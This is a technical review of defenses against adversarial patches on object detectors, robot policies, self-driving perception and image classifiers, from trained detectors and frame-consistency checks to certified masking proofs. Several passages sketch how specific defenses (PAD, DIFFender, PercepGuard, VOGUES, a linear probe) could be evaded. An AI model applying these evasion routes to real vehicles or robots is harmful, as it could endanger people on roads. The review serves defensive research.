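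Natural-looking patches were the hardest to defend against. Against one that resembles a dog, SAC and Ad-YOLO improved the score by 0.0 and 2.0 points, and DIFFender lowered it by 6.0. Against a second patch, made with a diffusion model, all three gained less than a point. PAD and NutNet gained between 7 and 13 points on these two patches. Both patches are less dangerous because having to look natural weakens the attack, and the undefended detectors still scored 73.5 and 71.2 against them.

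Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differ little from ordinary ones in fine detail, which Wu's group had blamed for the trained defenses' failures. When they compared the patches using features from an image-recognition network, the ordinary patches resembled each other, but the natural-looking ones were very different. On this account, the defenses fail on natural-looking patches because their training data contained nothing similar.

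Retraining supports this explanation. Zheng's group tested SAC on a patch designed for a cloak, which it had not seen in training. It scored 4.2, far below its lowest score in the table, which evidently leaves this attack out. After they retrained SAC on their own, more varied patches, still without the cloak, its score rose to 71.3. NAPGuard's score rose from 52.2 to 73.2, but Ad-YOLO's only from 18.3 to 22.4. But retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, an older collection of photographed patches, lowered its score on the cloak to 43.9.

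### Hard to optimize against

Zheng's group also attacked the defenses adaptively. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they reused the attacks from the papers that introduced those defenses. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the patch detector's output to the attacker's objective. They considered it impossible to trace gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they required the patch to match its surroundings in content and image quality.

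SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD was barely affected. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, and Jedi and Zmask also resisted the attack. SAC's result is striking because the same attack had lowered its score by only one point in its designers' tests. The designers had optimized a separate patch for each image and placed it at random, while Zheng's group put one universal patch on every person. A good result against an adaptive attack may therefore not hold in a different setting.

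Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses with complex or random components are relatively robust, because PAD's segmentation model and DIFFender's random noise make it hard for the attacker to get useful gradients. This doesn't follow, since robustness depends on which patches exist within the threat model, and a patch can exist even if one search method fails to find it. Zheng and colleagues cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* for their definition of an adaptive attack, but its title contradicts their inference.

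An attacker can get around DIFFender's randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs with different noise. Against PAD, they can approximate the steps that have no gradient, or use a search that needs only the detector's output. They could also exploit PAD's rule of removing a region only if its map covers more than half of that region. If the segmentation model draws a patch and the shirt around it as one region, the patch may stay. The attack in the benchmark forced the patch to blend in instead of targeting this step. That condition is stricter than evading PAD requires and may have weakened the attack.

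Zheng's group give a better argument for Jedi, which detects high entropy, and Zmask, which detects strong activations. They argue that a patch loses its power when the attacker suppresses these features. But they tested Jedi with an attack from Jedi's own designers, and Zhang's group later used a T-shirt patch to lower the score of a detector defended by Jedi to 27.4.

### A comparison with certified defenses

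The benchmark includes two certified defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, whose guarantees cover patches that hide objects. Zheng and colleagues compared them with the empirical defenses under one published attack, T-SEA, with a limited number of patches. With one patch and the YOLOv3 detector, average precision was 32.2 without a defense, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 69.2 with ObjectSeeker. Of the empirical defenses, PAD reached 86.6, and NAPGuard and NutNet both reached 87.4. The results on Faster R-CNN were similar.

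This comparison does not show that the learned defenses are safer. The T-SEA patches are fixed, and their designers optimized them to fool object detectors without considering these defenses. The test measures performance on one patch out of the enormous number that the threat model allows. A certificate gives a lower bound that holds for all of them, for the objects it covers, but this comparison does not report that bound. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for NutNet or NAPGuard. SAC scored 61.9 in this comparison and 4.2 against the cloak, which gives an idea of how large the gap between tested and worst-case performance can be.

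Average precision is also a poor measure of DetectorGuard, which raises an alert but leaves the patch in the image. If the detector misses a pedestrian, that lowers the score even when DetectorGuard correctly raised an alert.

The comparison does show that defenses with proofs do worse against known attacks. NutNet may be a reasonable choice for someone who expects attackers to download a published patch, but there is little reason to trust the 87.4 figure if an attacker studies the defense first.

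### Patches that the detector has not seen

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied how to tell whether an image contains a patch. They pasted each of ten published patches into 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO. They then trained a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network to separate patched images from clean ones.

When the classifier was trained and tested on the same patch in different photographs, the best combination was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet, but this task requires little more than recognizing a familiar picture. When it was trained on one patch and had to detect the other nine, the best averages fell to 79.9% and 76.9%, and some combinations scored below 60%, not far above guessing. Adding ordinary camera-like noise lowered accuracy by another five or six points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the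 high scores on familiar patches can give a false sense of security.

Features from VGG16, an older convolutional network, were best for familiar patches, but features from a vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to each other, were best for new ones. A developer who tested only on familiar patches would therefore have chosen a network that was not the best one for new patches.

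A real developer would train on more than one patch, and SAC's recovery after retraining suggests that this variety would close part of the gap. However, none of the ten patches was designed to escape the detector. An attacker who can query or copy the detector would search for a patch that the classifier misses.

### Reading a robot policy's internal activations

All the defenses so far examine the image or the model's output. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, looked for patches in the internal activations of robot policies. They worked in simulation with a policy called π0.5. At each step, their program averages the activations in one early layer of the policy into a vector h and computes

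p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are learned from runs with and without a patch. If p exceeds a threshold, the program reports an attack. This is a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is, and it costs almost nothing because the policy has to compute h anyway.

The patch appeared in either 3 or 10 intervals of ten frames each. With 3 intervals, the probe flagged 81.8% of the patched frames and 0.4% of the clean ones. With 10, it flagged 84.9% and 0.7%. These false positive rates are low, but a run has hundreds of frames, and the reported precision implies an average of about two false alerts per run with 3 intervals and three with 10. An operator would probably want several flagged frames in a row before stopping the robot.

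The probe seems to have learned the texture of its training patch more than the patch's effect on the policy. It flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 5.7% of those with a white patch and 2.2% of those with a black one. A patch's appearance was a poor guide to the harm it did. An ordinary, unoptimized picture of a robot gripper reduced the policy's success rate to 4.4% with ten intervals, while the optimized patch reduced it only to 26.0%. A separate probe that Horiba's group trained for the gripper picture raised false alerts on 9.5% of clean frames.

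They report no attack aimed at the probe. One would be easy to set up, because p is a smooth function of the image and an attacker who knows w and b can add p to the objective. It is unclear whether the attack would succeed, since the patch would have to disturb the robot's movements without changing the activations along this one direction.

Horiba and colleagues use the alert to trigger a repair. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, to find a feature that rises when the patch is visible, and they weaken it whenever the probe fires. With ten intervals, this raised the success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without a patch. When the patch stayed in view for the whole run, the repair lowered success from 12.4% to 9.0%, and to 7.4% with perfect detection of the patch. For a robot under continuous attack, stopping at the alert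 would be safer than continuing with this repair.

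## Checking agreement across frames, viewpoints and sensors

A car's camera records a pedestrian in many frames, at changing distances and angles. The car may also have a speed sensor and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The data on a real object should be consistent across frames and sensors, and several detectors raise an alert when it isn't. Most of them check the vision model's output rather than the pixels, so they don't need a description of what a patch looks like. Their designers expect that an attacker who can fool the model in one frame will struggle to make the other frames and sensor readings match the false result.

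### Comparing a frame with its neighbours

AdvIT (Xiao et al., 2019) looks for video frames that are inconsistent with earlier ones. It estimates optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between frames, and uses it to predict the current frame from an earlier one. It then runs the vision model on both the real and predicted frames and reports an attack if the outputs differ too much. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that AdvIT raises an alert but does not repair the video.

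*PAT* (2021) describes a similar detector that checks a frame using the frames just before and after it. The detector computes "transition frames", which keep only what changes between frames. A network learns to tell clean transition frames from copies with artificial disturbances added, so its training needs no real attacks.

These methods suit detecting faint noise that an attacker has fitted to individual frames. A sticker on the back of a truck moves with the truck, so the optical flow carries it into the predicted frame, and the model makes the same mistake on both the real and predicted frames. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, gives this as the reason universal patches defeat AdvIT.

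### Comparing the label with the movement

Man's group proposed PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its label. For each object, the car's software supplies a label c and a sequence of bounding boxes, each with a centre, a height and a width. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, predicts a second label c′ from the boxes alone. It can do so because a pedestrian's box is usually tall and narrow and drifts to the edge of the picture as the car passes, while the box of a car ahead stays near the centre. PercepGuard raises an alert if c′ differs from c. It needs only five frames, which take a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second.

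The group tested PercepGuard on BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam videos, with patches that made the object detector YOLOv3 label a car as a person. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of the successful attacks when the attacker did not account for it, and raised false alerts on 5% of unattacked objects. BDD100K has about 80 tracked objects per 40-second video, so if that rate held for all of them, each video would produce about four false alerts.

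An adaptive attacker has to change the boxes as well as the label. Man and colleagues had the attacker minimize

‖Δ‖ + μ₁·L_label + μ₂·L_track

where Δ is the change to the video, L_label measures how far YOLOv3 is from answering "person", L_track measures the same for the recurrent network, and μ₁ and μ₂ are weights. PercepGuard still caught 98.7% of these attacks when the patch was 20 by 20 pixels in a frame of 416 by 416. With a patch of 60 by 60, about 2% of the frame, it caught 85.7%.

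PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 42.4% when the attacker could alter everything except the sky. The method therefore benefits from limits on the region the attacker can alter. A patch on a car can change the shape of the car's bounding box, but it can't easily move the box elsewhere.

On real roads, the group showed attack images on a 40-inch monitor behind a truck or projected them onto the truck, and PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, including all the adaptive ones. However, the monitor corresponded to the 20-pixel patch, which rarely escaped detection in simulation either. In the two attacks that PercepGuard missed, the monitor showed an unoptimized picture of a person while both vehicles moved at 2 miles per hour, a believable speed for a pedestrian.

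PercepGuard did worse in other groups' tests. Feng and colleagues, who developed a competing defense called defensive patches, built 147 attacked sequences in which YOLOv3 labeled cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, was 0.781 out of 1. The detection and false alert rates originally reported for PercepGuard would give an F1 score of about 0.97 on a set with equal numbers of clean and attacked sequences.

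PercepGuard does much worse if the attacker doesn't change the object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts bounding boxes slightly, so that a car wrongly predicts where another vehicle will go. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. Man's group designed it to detect false labels, so this doesn't contradict their results, but it shows how narrow the check is.

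In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested PercepGuard on drones that follow a person, using a patterned umbrella that distorts the tracker's box around that person. PercepGuard flagged 60.7% of attacks on average when the pattern was optimized without a consistency requirement, and 2.8% when it was optimized with one. With the requirement, the attack's success rate fell by less than two percentage points on two of the four trackers and rose on the other two. This suggests that looking consistent did not conflict with fooling the tracker.

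### Checking an object's parts and surroundings

Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, designed a detector for attacks that move or delete a tracker's box. It uses the fact that a visible person has a head and limbs, and a visible car has wheels and bumpers. A separate model, a pose estimator, finds these parts in each frame, and the program draws a box around each set of parts. It then compares every such box P with every box T from the tracker:

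IoU(P, T) = area of overlap / area covered by either box

A pair can match if this ratio is at least 0.5. The program looks for an assignment that pairs every tracked object with exactly one set of parts, and raises an alert if there is none. For example, if an attacker shifts a pedestrian's box to the side of the road, the box contains no parts, so it can't be matched with the pedestrian's. If the assignment succeeds, a recurrent network scores how plausibly the parts have moved over several frames, and a low score also triggers an alert.

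VOGUES caught 99.5% of digital attacks on images of pedestrians and all those on vehicles when the attacker didn't account for it. In physical tests, it caught every attack on pedestrians and about 91% of those on vehicles. Muller and colleagues report false alerts on 1.78% of clean driving samples and 2.98% of clean surveillance samples, but 3.29% overall. These figures can't all be right, because an overall rate must lie between the rates of its parts.

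VOGUES had mixed results against adaptive attackers. An attacker who could change the digital image without physical limits always succeeded, but the changes had to be 49.9% stronger on average, although the abstract says 30 times. In 40 simulated driving videos where the attacker could change only surfaces that a projector could reach, the attacker's success rate dropped by just 15%. With a real projector, VOGUES caught every adaptive attack that fooled the tracker.

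Muller and colleagues attribute the last result to ambient light, which washes out the projected pattern, and estimate that an attack in daylight would need a projector costing about $375,000. Man's group make the same argument for PercepGuard. But that cost doesn't limit an attacker with a printed patch, which reflects daylight like any other surface. A printed patch can't change from frame to frame, but Xie's group showed with their umbrella that a fixed pattern can be enough.

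Xie and colleagues also tested a version of VOGUES, for which they had to retrain the network that checks the movement of the parts. This version flagged 88.8% of the ordinary umbrella attacks and 52.4% of those optimized for consistency, but an umbrella without any adversarial pattern also triggered alerts 66.3% of the time. Alerts in this setting therefore mostly reflect the presence of an open umbrella.

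*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks a label against the object's texture, its behaviour and its relations to other objects in the scene. If a patch causes a car to be labelled a pedestrian, the rest of the car still has the texture of a vehicle, and it still travels in a lane at the speed of traffic. In repeated drives with and without PhySense, the vehicle's path differed by less than 3 cm on average along each axis, so the checks barely disturbed the driving. Performance dropped slightly when one object hid part of another. An attacker has to satisfy more conditions than with PercepGuard, but most of the evidence still comes from the camera that records the patch.

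### Adding cameras and other sensors

A second sensor helps most if the attacker can't influence it. Man's group tested this with a version of PercepGuard whose recurrent network also receives the car's velocity from its speed sensor and the other object's relative velocity from lidar or radar. They trained and tested it in a driving simulator, where it raised false alerts on about 8% of clean objects. The table shows how many adaptive attacks with a 60-pixel patch it detected, depending on which sensors the attacker controlled.

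| Instruments under the attacker's control | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 72.7% |

The abstract gives the 99% detection rate alongside a 5% false alert rate, but the 5% comes from the BDD100K videos. The 85.7% and 99.4% figures also come from different datasets, so the extra sensors may not account for the whole increase.

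Controlling the lidar helps the attacker little, because the camera already reveals relative speed through changes in the size of an object's box. The car's own speed is new information, and Man and colleagues note that an attacker would have to get within a few centimetres of the sensor to falsify it. When the attacker controlled all three instruments, PercepGuard caught fewer attacks than the simpler version had caught on BDD100K. Man and colleagues suggest that a network with more inputs gives the attacker more to exploit.

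A second camera is not a fully independent check. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes a detector that learns what is normal across successive frames from three cameras with overlapping views. This should help if an attacker interferes with only one camera. But two cameras see a printed patch in the overlapping area from similar positions, and both may feed models with the same weaknesses.

Lidar is a better check against a flat sticker, because the sticker hardly changes the surface shape that lidar measures. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the camera, the lidar should still detect an obstacle, and a system can raise an alert when the two disagree. Man and colleagues suggest this check for hidden objects because PercepGuard needs a bounding box, which a hidden object doesn't have.

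An attacker can respond by changing the shape. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied systems that combine the two sensors, as most production self-driving systems do. The case for combining them is that an attacker supposedly can't deceive all the sensors at once. Cao's group optimized an object's shape so that the combined system would miss it, 3D-printed the object, and recorded it with real cameras and lidar. The attack worked from different positions and against other methods of combining the sensors.

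In the camera image, this object is still a bounded region, much like a patch. Limiting its size does not limit how many sensors it can fool. Adding lidar does make an attack harder, because parts of the lidar processing have no usable gradient, so Cao and colleagues had to solve a harder problem than a sticker poses.

### Why ten frames are not ten independent tests

Whatever makes a detector miss a printed patch in one frame will probably still be present in the next, because both frames show the same pattern to the same model. Multiplying the miss rates for each frame therefore understates the chance of missing the patch in all of them. For a detector that catches the patch in 90% of frames, the chance of missing it in ten frames would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, only if its errors were independent.

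Let q be the probability that the detector misses a particular patch in one frame. Even if chance alone decides the result in each frame once the patch is fixed, the probability of missing a patch in all n frames is

E[qⁿ] ≥ (E[q])ⁿ

where E is the average over patches. The two sides are equal only if every patch is equally hard to detect. Take a detector that always catches nine patches out of ten and never catches the tenth. It has the same 90% detection rate per frame, but it misses one attack in ten, no matter how many frames it examines. An attacker who can test patches beforehand will choose the tenth, and then the detector misses every attack.

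Checking more frames also adds false alerts. If a detector raises a false alert on 5% of clean frames and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one in 40% of ten-frame sequences. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the figure stays at 5%. Extra frames can therefore add many false alerts while catching few additional patches, because false alerts from glare or motion blur can be fairly independent across frames while misses caused by a patch are strongly correlated.

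Camera movement does not necessarily break the correlation. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern whose effect depends on the viewing angle. As a car approaches the camouflaged object, its estimate of the object's position shifts smoothly, as if the object were really moving, and the car brakes unnecessarily. A check for sudden jumps would find little in such a sequence. The tests used public datasets and a limited set of models, so it is unclear how widely the attack works.

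Xie's group saw something similar with VisionGuard, a defense that compares a drone's movement with a forecast. They simulated a drone under attack and one following a person normally, and tried different alarm thresholds. The attack never triggered the alarm, even at thresholds where normal tracking did. They tested only one sequence of each kind, but a plausible explanation is that trackers are built to produce smooth results and therefore also smooth the effect of an attack.

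### Cars that remember traffic signs

Commercial cars also combine frames, though more for convenience than security. Wang and colleagues, who found that published attacks mostly fail on commercial cars, tested how four car models handle traffic signs. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars continued to treat the sign as present until they had passed its position.

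This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. Inventing a sign becomes easier, since one successful moment is enough. Wang's group divided the approach to a sign into m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorize a detection. With f_j as the success rate of the attack in stretch j, they estimated:

hiding a sign: f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

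inventing a sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

If an attacker has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, they hide a sign in all five 3% of the time and invent one in at least one stretch 97% of the time. The group applied these formulas to measurements of printed attacks on stop signs. One hiding attack succeeded in an average of 56.8% of frames, but in only an estimated 6.6% of whole approaches. The most successful of the three hiding attacks fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. An attack that invents stop signs succeeded in an estimated 87.6% of approaches when the attacker knew the model, and in 64.2% when the attack had to transfer to a different one.

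These formulas multiply probabilities as if the stretches were independent, but that assumption fails for printed patches. The group's drives suggest strong correlation, because each combination they tested gave the same result on all three drives. The formula gives transferred hiding attacks an average success rate of 12.6%. If that were the chance on each drive, a given combination would succeed on all three about one time in 500, but two of the 30 combinations did. Success seems to depend more on the match between the patch and the car's model than on chance differences between drives.

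Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs may be a major reason so many attacks failed. Their results give this only weak support. Both successful attacks were on a car with this memory, while all six attacks they tried on the one car without it failed. The attackers also had no access to the cars' models, which may explain most of the failures.

The asymmetry applies to any system that combines frames. Accepting an object after a single detection makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real object but easier to create a false one. Requiring detection in every frame has the opposite effect.

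### What a proof would have to assume

Suppose a system has n channels, which may be frames or sensors, and an attacker controls at most k of them, while every other channel gives the correct label. If the system raises an alert whenever any two channels disagree, it can't silently return a wrong label as long as k is less than n, because at least one channel will still give the correct label. A majority vote guarantees the correct label only if k is less than n/2. With three channels, the system can therefore detect an attack that would change the label even if the attacker controls two of them, but a majority vote is sure to recover the correct label only if the attacker controls at most one.

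The bound on k is hard to justify. A patch that stays in view for ten frames can influence all ten, so k equals n and nothing is guaranteed. Cao's object affects both camera and lidar, so k can be two out of two for that pair. A bound is more believable for the car's speed sensor, which a roadside object can't affect, but speed alone doesn't identify an object. The unaffected channels also have to be correct, and no sensor is always correct.

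Muller and colleagues support VOGUES with a theorem from an earlier defense, KEMLP. It gives conditions under which several models together are more robust than the tracker alone, including sufficient accuracy on attacked inputs. An adaptive attacker tries to reduce that accuracy, so the theorem doesn't rule out any particular attack. To certify a defense based on agreement, a defender needs at least one channel that the patch provably cannot affect, and masked copies of a single image can provide one.

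## Proving detection by masking every possible location

If a grey square covers a patch completely, nothing from the attacker remains in the image, so the classifier gives the same answer as it would for the clean photograph with the same square on it. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can make copies of the image with the square in every possible place and compare the answers. These masked copies serve the same purpose as the frames and sensors in the previous section, except that at least one of them is provably free of the patch.

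### The Minority Reports defense

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) built a detector on this idea for small images in *Minority Reports Defense*. They tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. To protect a 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image against a 5 by 5 patch, the detector slides a 7 by 7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time. This produces 22 × 22 = 484 masked images, and the detector records the classifier's prediction for each one in a grid.

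The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so it covers the whole patch at nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3 by 3 block of the grid. If the classifier stays accurate when a grey square hides part of the image, it predicts the true label at all nine. At most other positions it may predict the attacker's label, which leaves the correct predictions as a small minority cluster that gives the defense its name.

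Every 3 by 3 block votes for a label if all nine of its answers agree, and abstains otherwise. The defense returns the label if all the votes are for the same one, and raises an alert if they differ. An attacker can't cause an undetected error as long as the block that hides the patch votes for the true label. Any vote for another label then triggers an alert, and if there is no such vote, the defense returns the true label.

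The full version is more lenient. For each label, it drops the lowest of the nine confidence scores in a block and averages the other eight, and the block votes if the average reaches a threshold τ. McCoyd and colleagues give the example of a clean digit that the classifier read as a 3 under most masks and as a 5 under a cluster of them. The strict rule raises an alert, because a real 5 with a patch that imitates a 3 could produce the same grid. At τ = 0.9, the blocks in the cluster abstain and the defense accepts the image, but it could also miss a patch underneath those blocks.

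An image is certified if every block votes for the true label when no patch is present. The table gives the results for 5 by 5 patches at three thresholds. Clean accuracy here counts only images that the defense labels correctly without raising an alert.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | Low τ: clean / certified | Middle τ: clean / certified | High τ: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 95.1% / 94.9% | 99.0% / 75.8% | 99.4% / 64.2% |
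| Fashion-MNIST | 93.8% | 85.4% / 84.3% | 93.0% / 69.4% | 93.9% / 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 78.8% / 77.6% | 90.6% / 62.1% | 92.4% / 43.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the certified defense of Chiang's group had reached 30.3% certified accuracy with 47.8% clean accuracy. McCoyd and colleagues' result is a large improvement, as they say, but it certifies only detection, whereas Chiang's defense certifies recovery.

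The classifier needs special training. McCoyd's group hid a random square in every training image and gave the network a second input that marks the hidden pixels. They found the defense "extremely ineffective" without this training. The training changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The proof has a gap near the border of the image, at least for the grid as McCoyd and colleagues describe it. A patch in the corner lies inside only one of the 484 squares, instead of the usual nine, because the other eight would extend past the edge. The attacker can then influence every block, and the corner block may abstain while all the others vote for the wrong label. This problem affects 176 of the 576 places where a 5 by 5 patch can sit. Letting the squares overhang the edge by up to two pixels fixes it, but raises the number of masked images to 676.

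The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle. On a 224 by 224 image with a 32-pixel patch, sliding a 34-pixel square one pixel at a time takes 36,481 runs of the classifier. McCoyd's group suggest moving the square in larger steps of s pixels and making it p + 3s pixels wide, where p is the width of the patch. With steps of 33 pixels, the square would be 131 pixels wide and hide about a third of the image. It has to be this wide so that it covers the patch from nine different positions.

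### One mask is enough

Later defenses need only one mask that covers the patch. Under their common rule, which *CrossCert* describes, the defense raises an alert if the classifier's prediction for any masked image differs from its prediction for the unmasked image. *PatchGuard++* (2021) and *PatchCensor* use versions of this rule.

The rule requires a covering mask set, which is a set of masks such that every allowed patch position lies wholly inside at least one of them. Let f be the classifier, and let z_M be the image z with every pixel under the mask M painted grey. The rule is

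alert on z if f(z_M) ≠ f(z) for at least one mask M in the set

Now take a clean image x with true label y, and suppose that the classifier gives the true label under every mask, so that f(x_M) = y for all M. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* calls this condition one-masking agreement on y. The theorem states that for every patched version x' in A(x), either f(x') = y or the rule raises an alert. The proof takes four steps:

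1. The attacker has changed x only inside some allowed region P. Because the mask set is covering, it contains a mask M* that covers all of P.
2. The masked images x'_M* and x_M* are identical. Under M* both are grey, and every pixel outside M* is also outside P, where the attacker has changed nothing.
3. The classifier gives identical images the same label, so f(x'_M*) = f(x_M*) = y.
4. If f(x') = y, the attack has failed. If f(x') ≠ y, then f(x') differs from f(x'_M*), and the rule raises an alert.

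Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. One of the masks covers the whole patch, and under that mask the classifier labels the image "stop" again. The two labels differ, so the system raises an alert without having to identify which mask covered the patch.

The second step of the proof holds whatever colours the attacker chooses, because the mask has erased them. The attacker may therefore know the model, the masks and the alert rule, and have unlimited computing power. They can work out which mask will cover the patch, but they can't change the prediction under that mask. The proof holds even if they can choose the unmasked prediction and the prediction under every mask that leaves part of the patch visible.

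Chiang's group broke detectors with abrupt thresholds by approximating the missing gradient. The gradient of f(x'_M*) with respect to the patch is also zero, but no approximation can help an attacker here, because this prediction doesn't depend on the patch at all. For the same reason, Xiang and colleagues don't test adaptive attacks against their own masking defense. The patch's appearance doesn't matter either. A natural-looking picture of a dog defeated several trained detectors, but the mask covers it like any other patch.

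The proof depends on how the program fills in the mask. A fixed grey works. Inpainting, which McCoyd and colleagues suggest might improve accuracy, would also work as long as it used only pixels outside the mask. The proof would fail if the patch could influence the filling, or if an earlier processing step had spread the patch's colours to neighbouring pixels.

Finally, the classifier must give the right answer under every mask. This requirement involves only clean images, so a defender can check it without guessing what an attacker might do.

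### Covering 37,249 positions with 36 masks

A 32 by 32 pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. It can start in any of 193 columns and 193 rows, so it has 37,249 possible positions. If the masks were exactly the size of the patch, the defender would need one for each position.

Xiang and colleagues give a formula for building a much smaller covering set from larger masks. The defender first decides how many masks, k, to place along each side of the image. For an image n pixels wide and a patch p pixels wide, the distance s between neighbouring masks (the stride) and the mask width m are

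s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. The masks start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, and the last one sits flush against the far edge.

This width is enough because the last mask that starts at or before a patch's first pixel starts at most s − 1 pixels before it. A mask s − 1 pixels wider than the patch therefore reaches the patch's far end. If the next mask would extend past the image's edge, a mask flush against the edge replaces it.

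For n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and the mask width is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Counting from zero, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 in each direction. A patch in columns 100 to 131 and rows 50 to 81 lies inside the mask that spans columns 99 to 162 and rows 33 to 96. Masks 63 pixels wide would be too narrow, because a patch in columns 32 to 63 would extend past the first mask, which ends at column 62, and begin before the second, which starts at column 33.

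The full set has 6 × 6 = 36 masks, and each hides 8.2% of the image to cover a 2% patch. The same formula gives the other choices in this table.

| Masks per side | Masks in total | Mask width in pixels | Share of image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 | 37,249 | 32 | 2.0% |
| 12 | 144 | 48 | 4.6% |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 96 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 32.7% |

Every set of masks in the table supports the same proof, but with fewer masks the classifier has to recognize objects with more of the image hidden. Xiang and colleagues use 36 masks by default, and the implementation in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* takes a manageable 0.16 seconds per image with that many.

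These masks don't cover a long, thin strip, even one with a much smaller area than the square patch. If the defender knows only the maximum area, the set needs masks for several shapes. Xiang and colleagues show that six rectangles can contain every rectangle of up to 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. For example, a rectangle of 12 by 83 pixels contains every one between 6 and 12 pixels high. The program then builds a set of masks for each of the six. To cover two patches anywhere in the image, the defender can apply the masks in pairs. A set of 36 masks gives 666 combinations.

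### Certified accuracy

Under this rule, a clean test image counts towards certified accuracy if the classifier labels it correctly both without a mask and under every mask:

certified accuracy = share of test images (x, y) with f(x) = y and f(x_M) = y for every mask M

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* reports that for 69.3% of ImageNet test photographs, no single patch of up to 32 pixels can cause an error without an alert. The researchers used 36 masks and a classifier with 82.5% clean accuracy, and they did not have to build any patches to establish this.

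Xiang and colleagues also rebuilt Minority Reports with a covering mask set and a modern classifier, which made it practical for ImageNet. Its certified accuracy reached 74.3%, but was only about 60% at a threshold that kept clean accuracy around 84%.

The theorem doesn't require the classifier to label the unmasked clean image correctly, but the definition of certified accuracy does. This extra requirement makes almost no difference on ImageNet. Of the 8,751 test images that the classifier got wrong without a mask, only one received the true label under every mask.

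When the classifier labels an image correctly, the same check determines both the certificate and the alert. If every masked prediction equals the correct label y, the image is certified and causes no alert. If any masked prediction differs, the image is not certified and causes a false alert, which happens for 16% of correctly labelled ImageNet photographs.

### What the certificate says about a new image

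In deployment the true label is unknown, so the system can only apply the alert rule. If it raises no alert, every masked prediction agrees with the unmasked one. When the image contains a patch, one of the masks covers it, so the returned label matches the classifier's prediction with the patch hidden. This holds for every image, certified or not, but that prediction may be wrong.

*PatchCensor* attributes such errors to the limits of the classifier and says that the attacker has no influence on them, but the attacker does have some. The attacker can't change the classifier's answer under the mask that covers the patch, but can choose where to put the patch, and so which mask covers it. If the classifier is wrong under one of 36 masks, the attacker can put the patch where that mask will cover it.

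*PatchCensor* also treats certified accuracy as a measure of how much to trust a prediction that has passed the test. That can be badly misleading during an attack. Suppose an attacker patches 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the system has a certified accuracy of 69.3%. In the worst case, the 693 certified images all trigger alerts and the other 307 get wrong labels without an alert. Every prediction that passes the test is then wrong, even though the theorem holds for every certified image. Certified accuracy is measured on a set of clean images before any attack, and it carries over to deployment only if the clean scenes there resemble the test images.

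Zhou and colleagues try to certify the input itself. If the input contains a patch, the clean original is one patch away from it, so a guarantee that the system returns the same label for every image one patch away from the input would cover the original too. They prove that earlier masking methods for recovering the label can never give this guarantee when a patch changes the predicted label of an image those methods had certified. Masking the patch restores the original label, so the predictions can't all agree. Their own method applies up to four masks at once, and its certified accuracy for patched ImageNet images is 35.1% with patches of 16 pixels. It assumes that every input is either clean or one patch away from a clean image that the classifier labels correctly.

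### How one wrong masked prediction voids the proof

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* gives an example from GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. The classifier correctly labels an unmasked 50 km/h sign. It still labels the sign as 50 km/h under many masks, but as 100 km/h under others.

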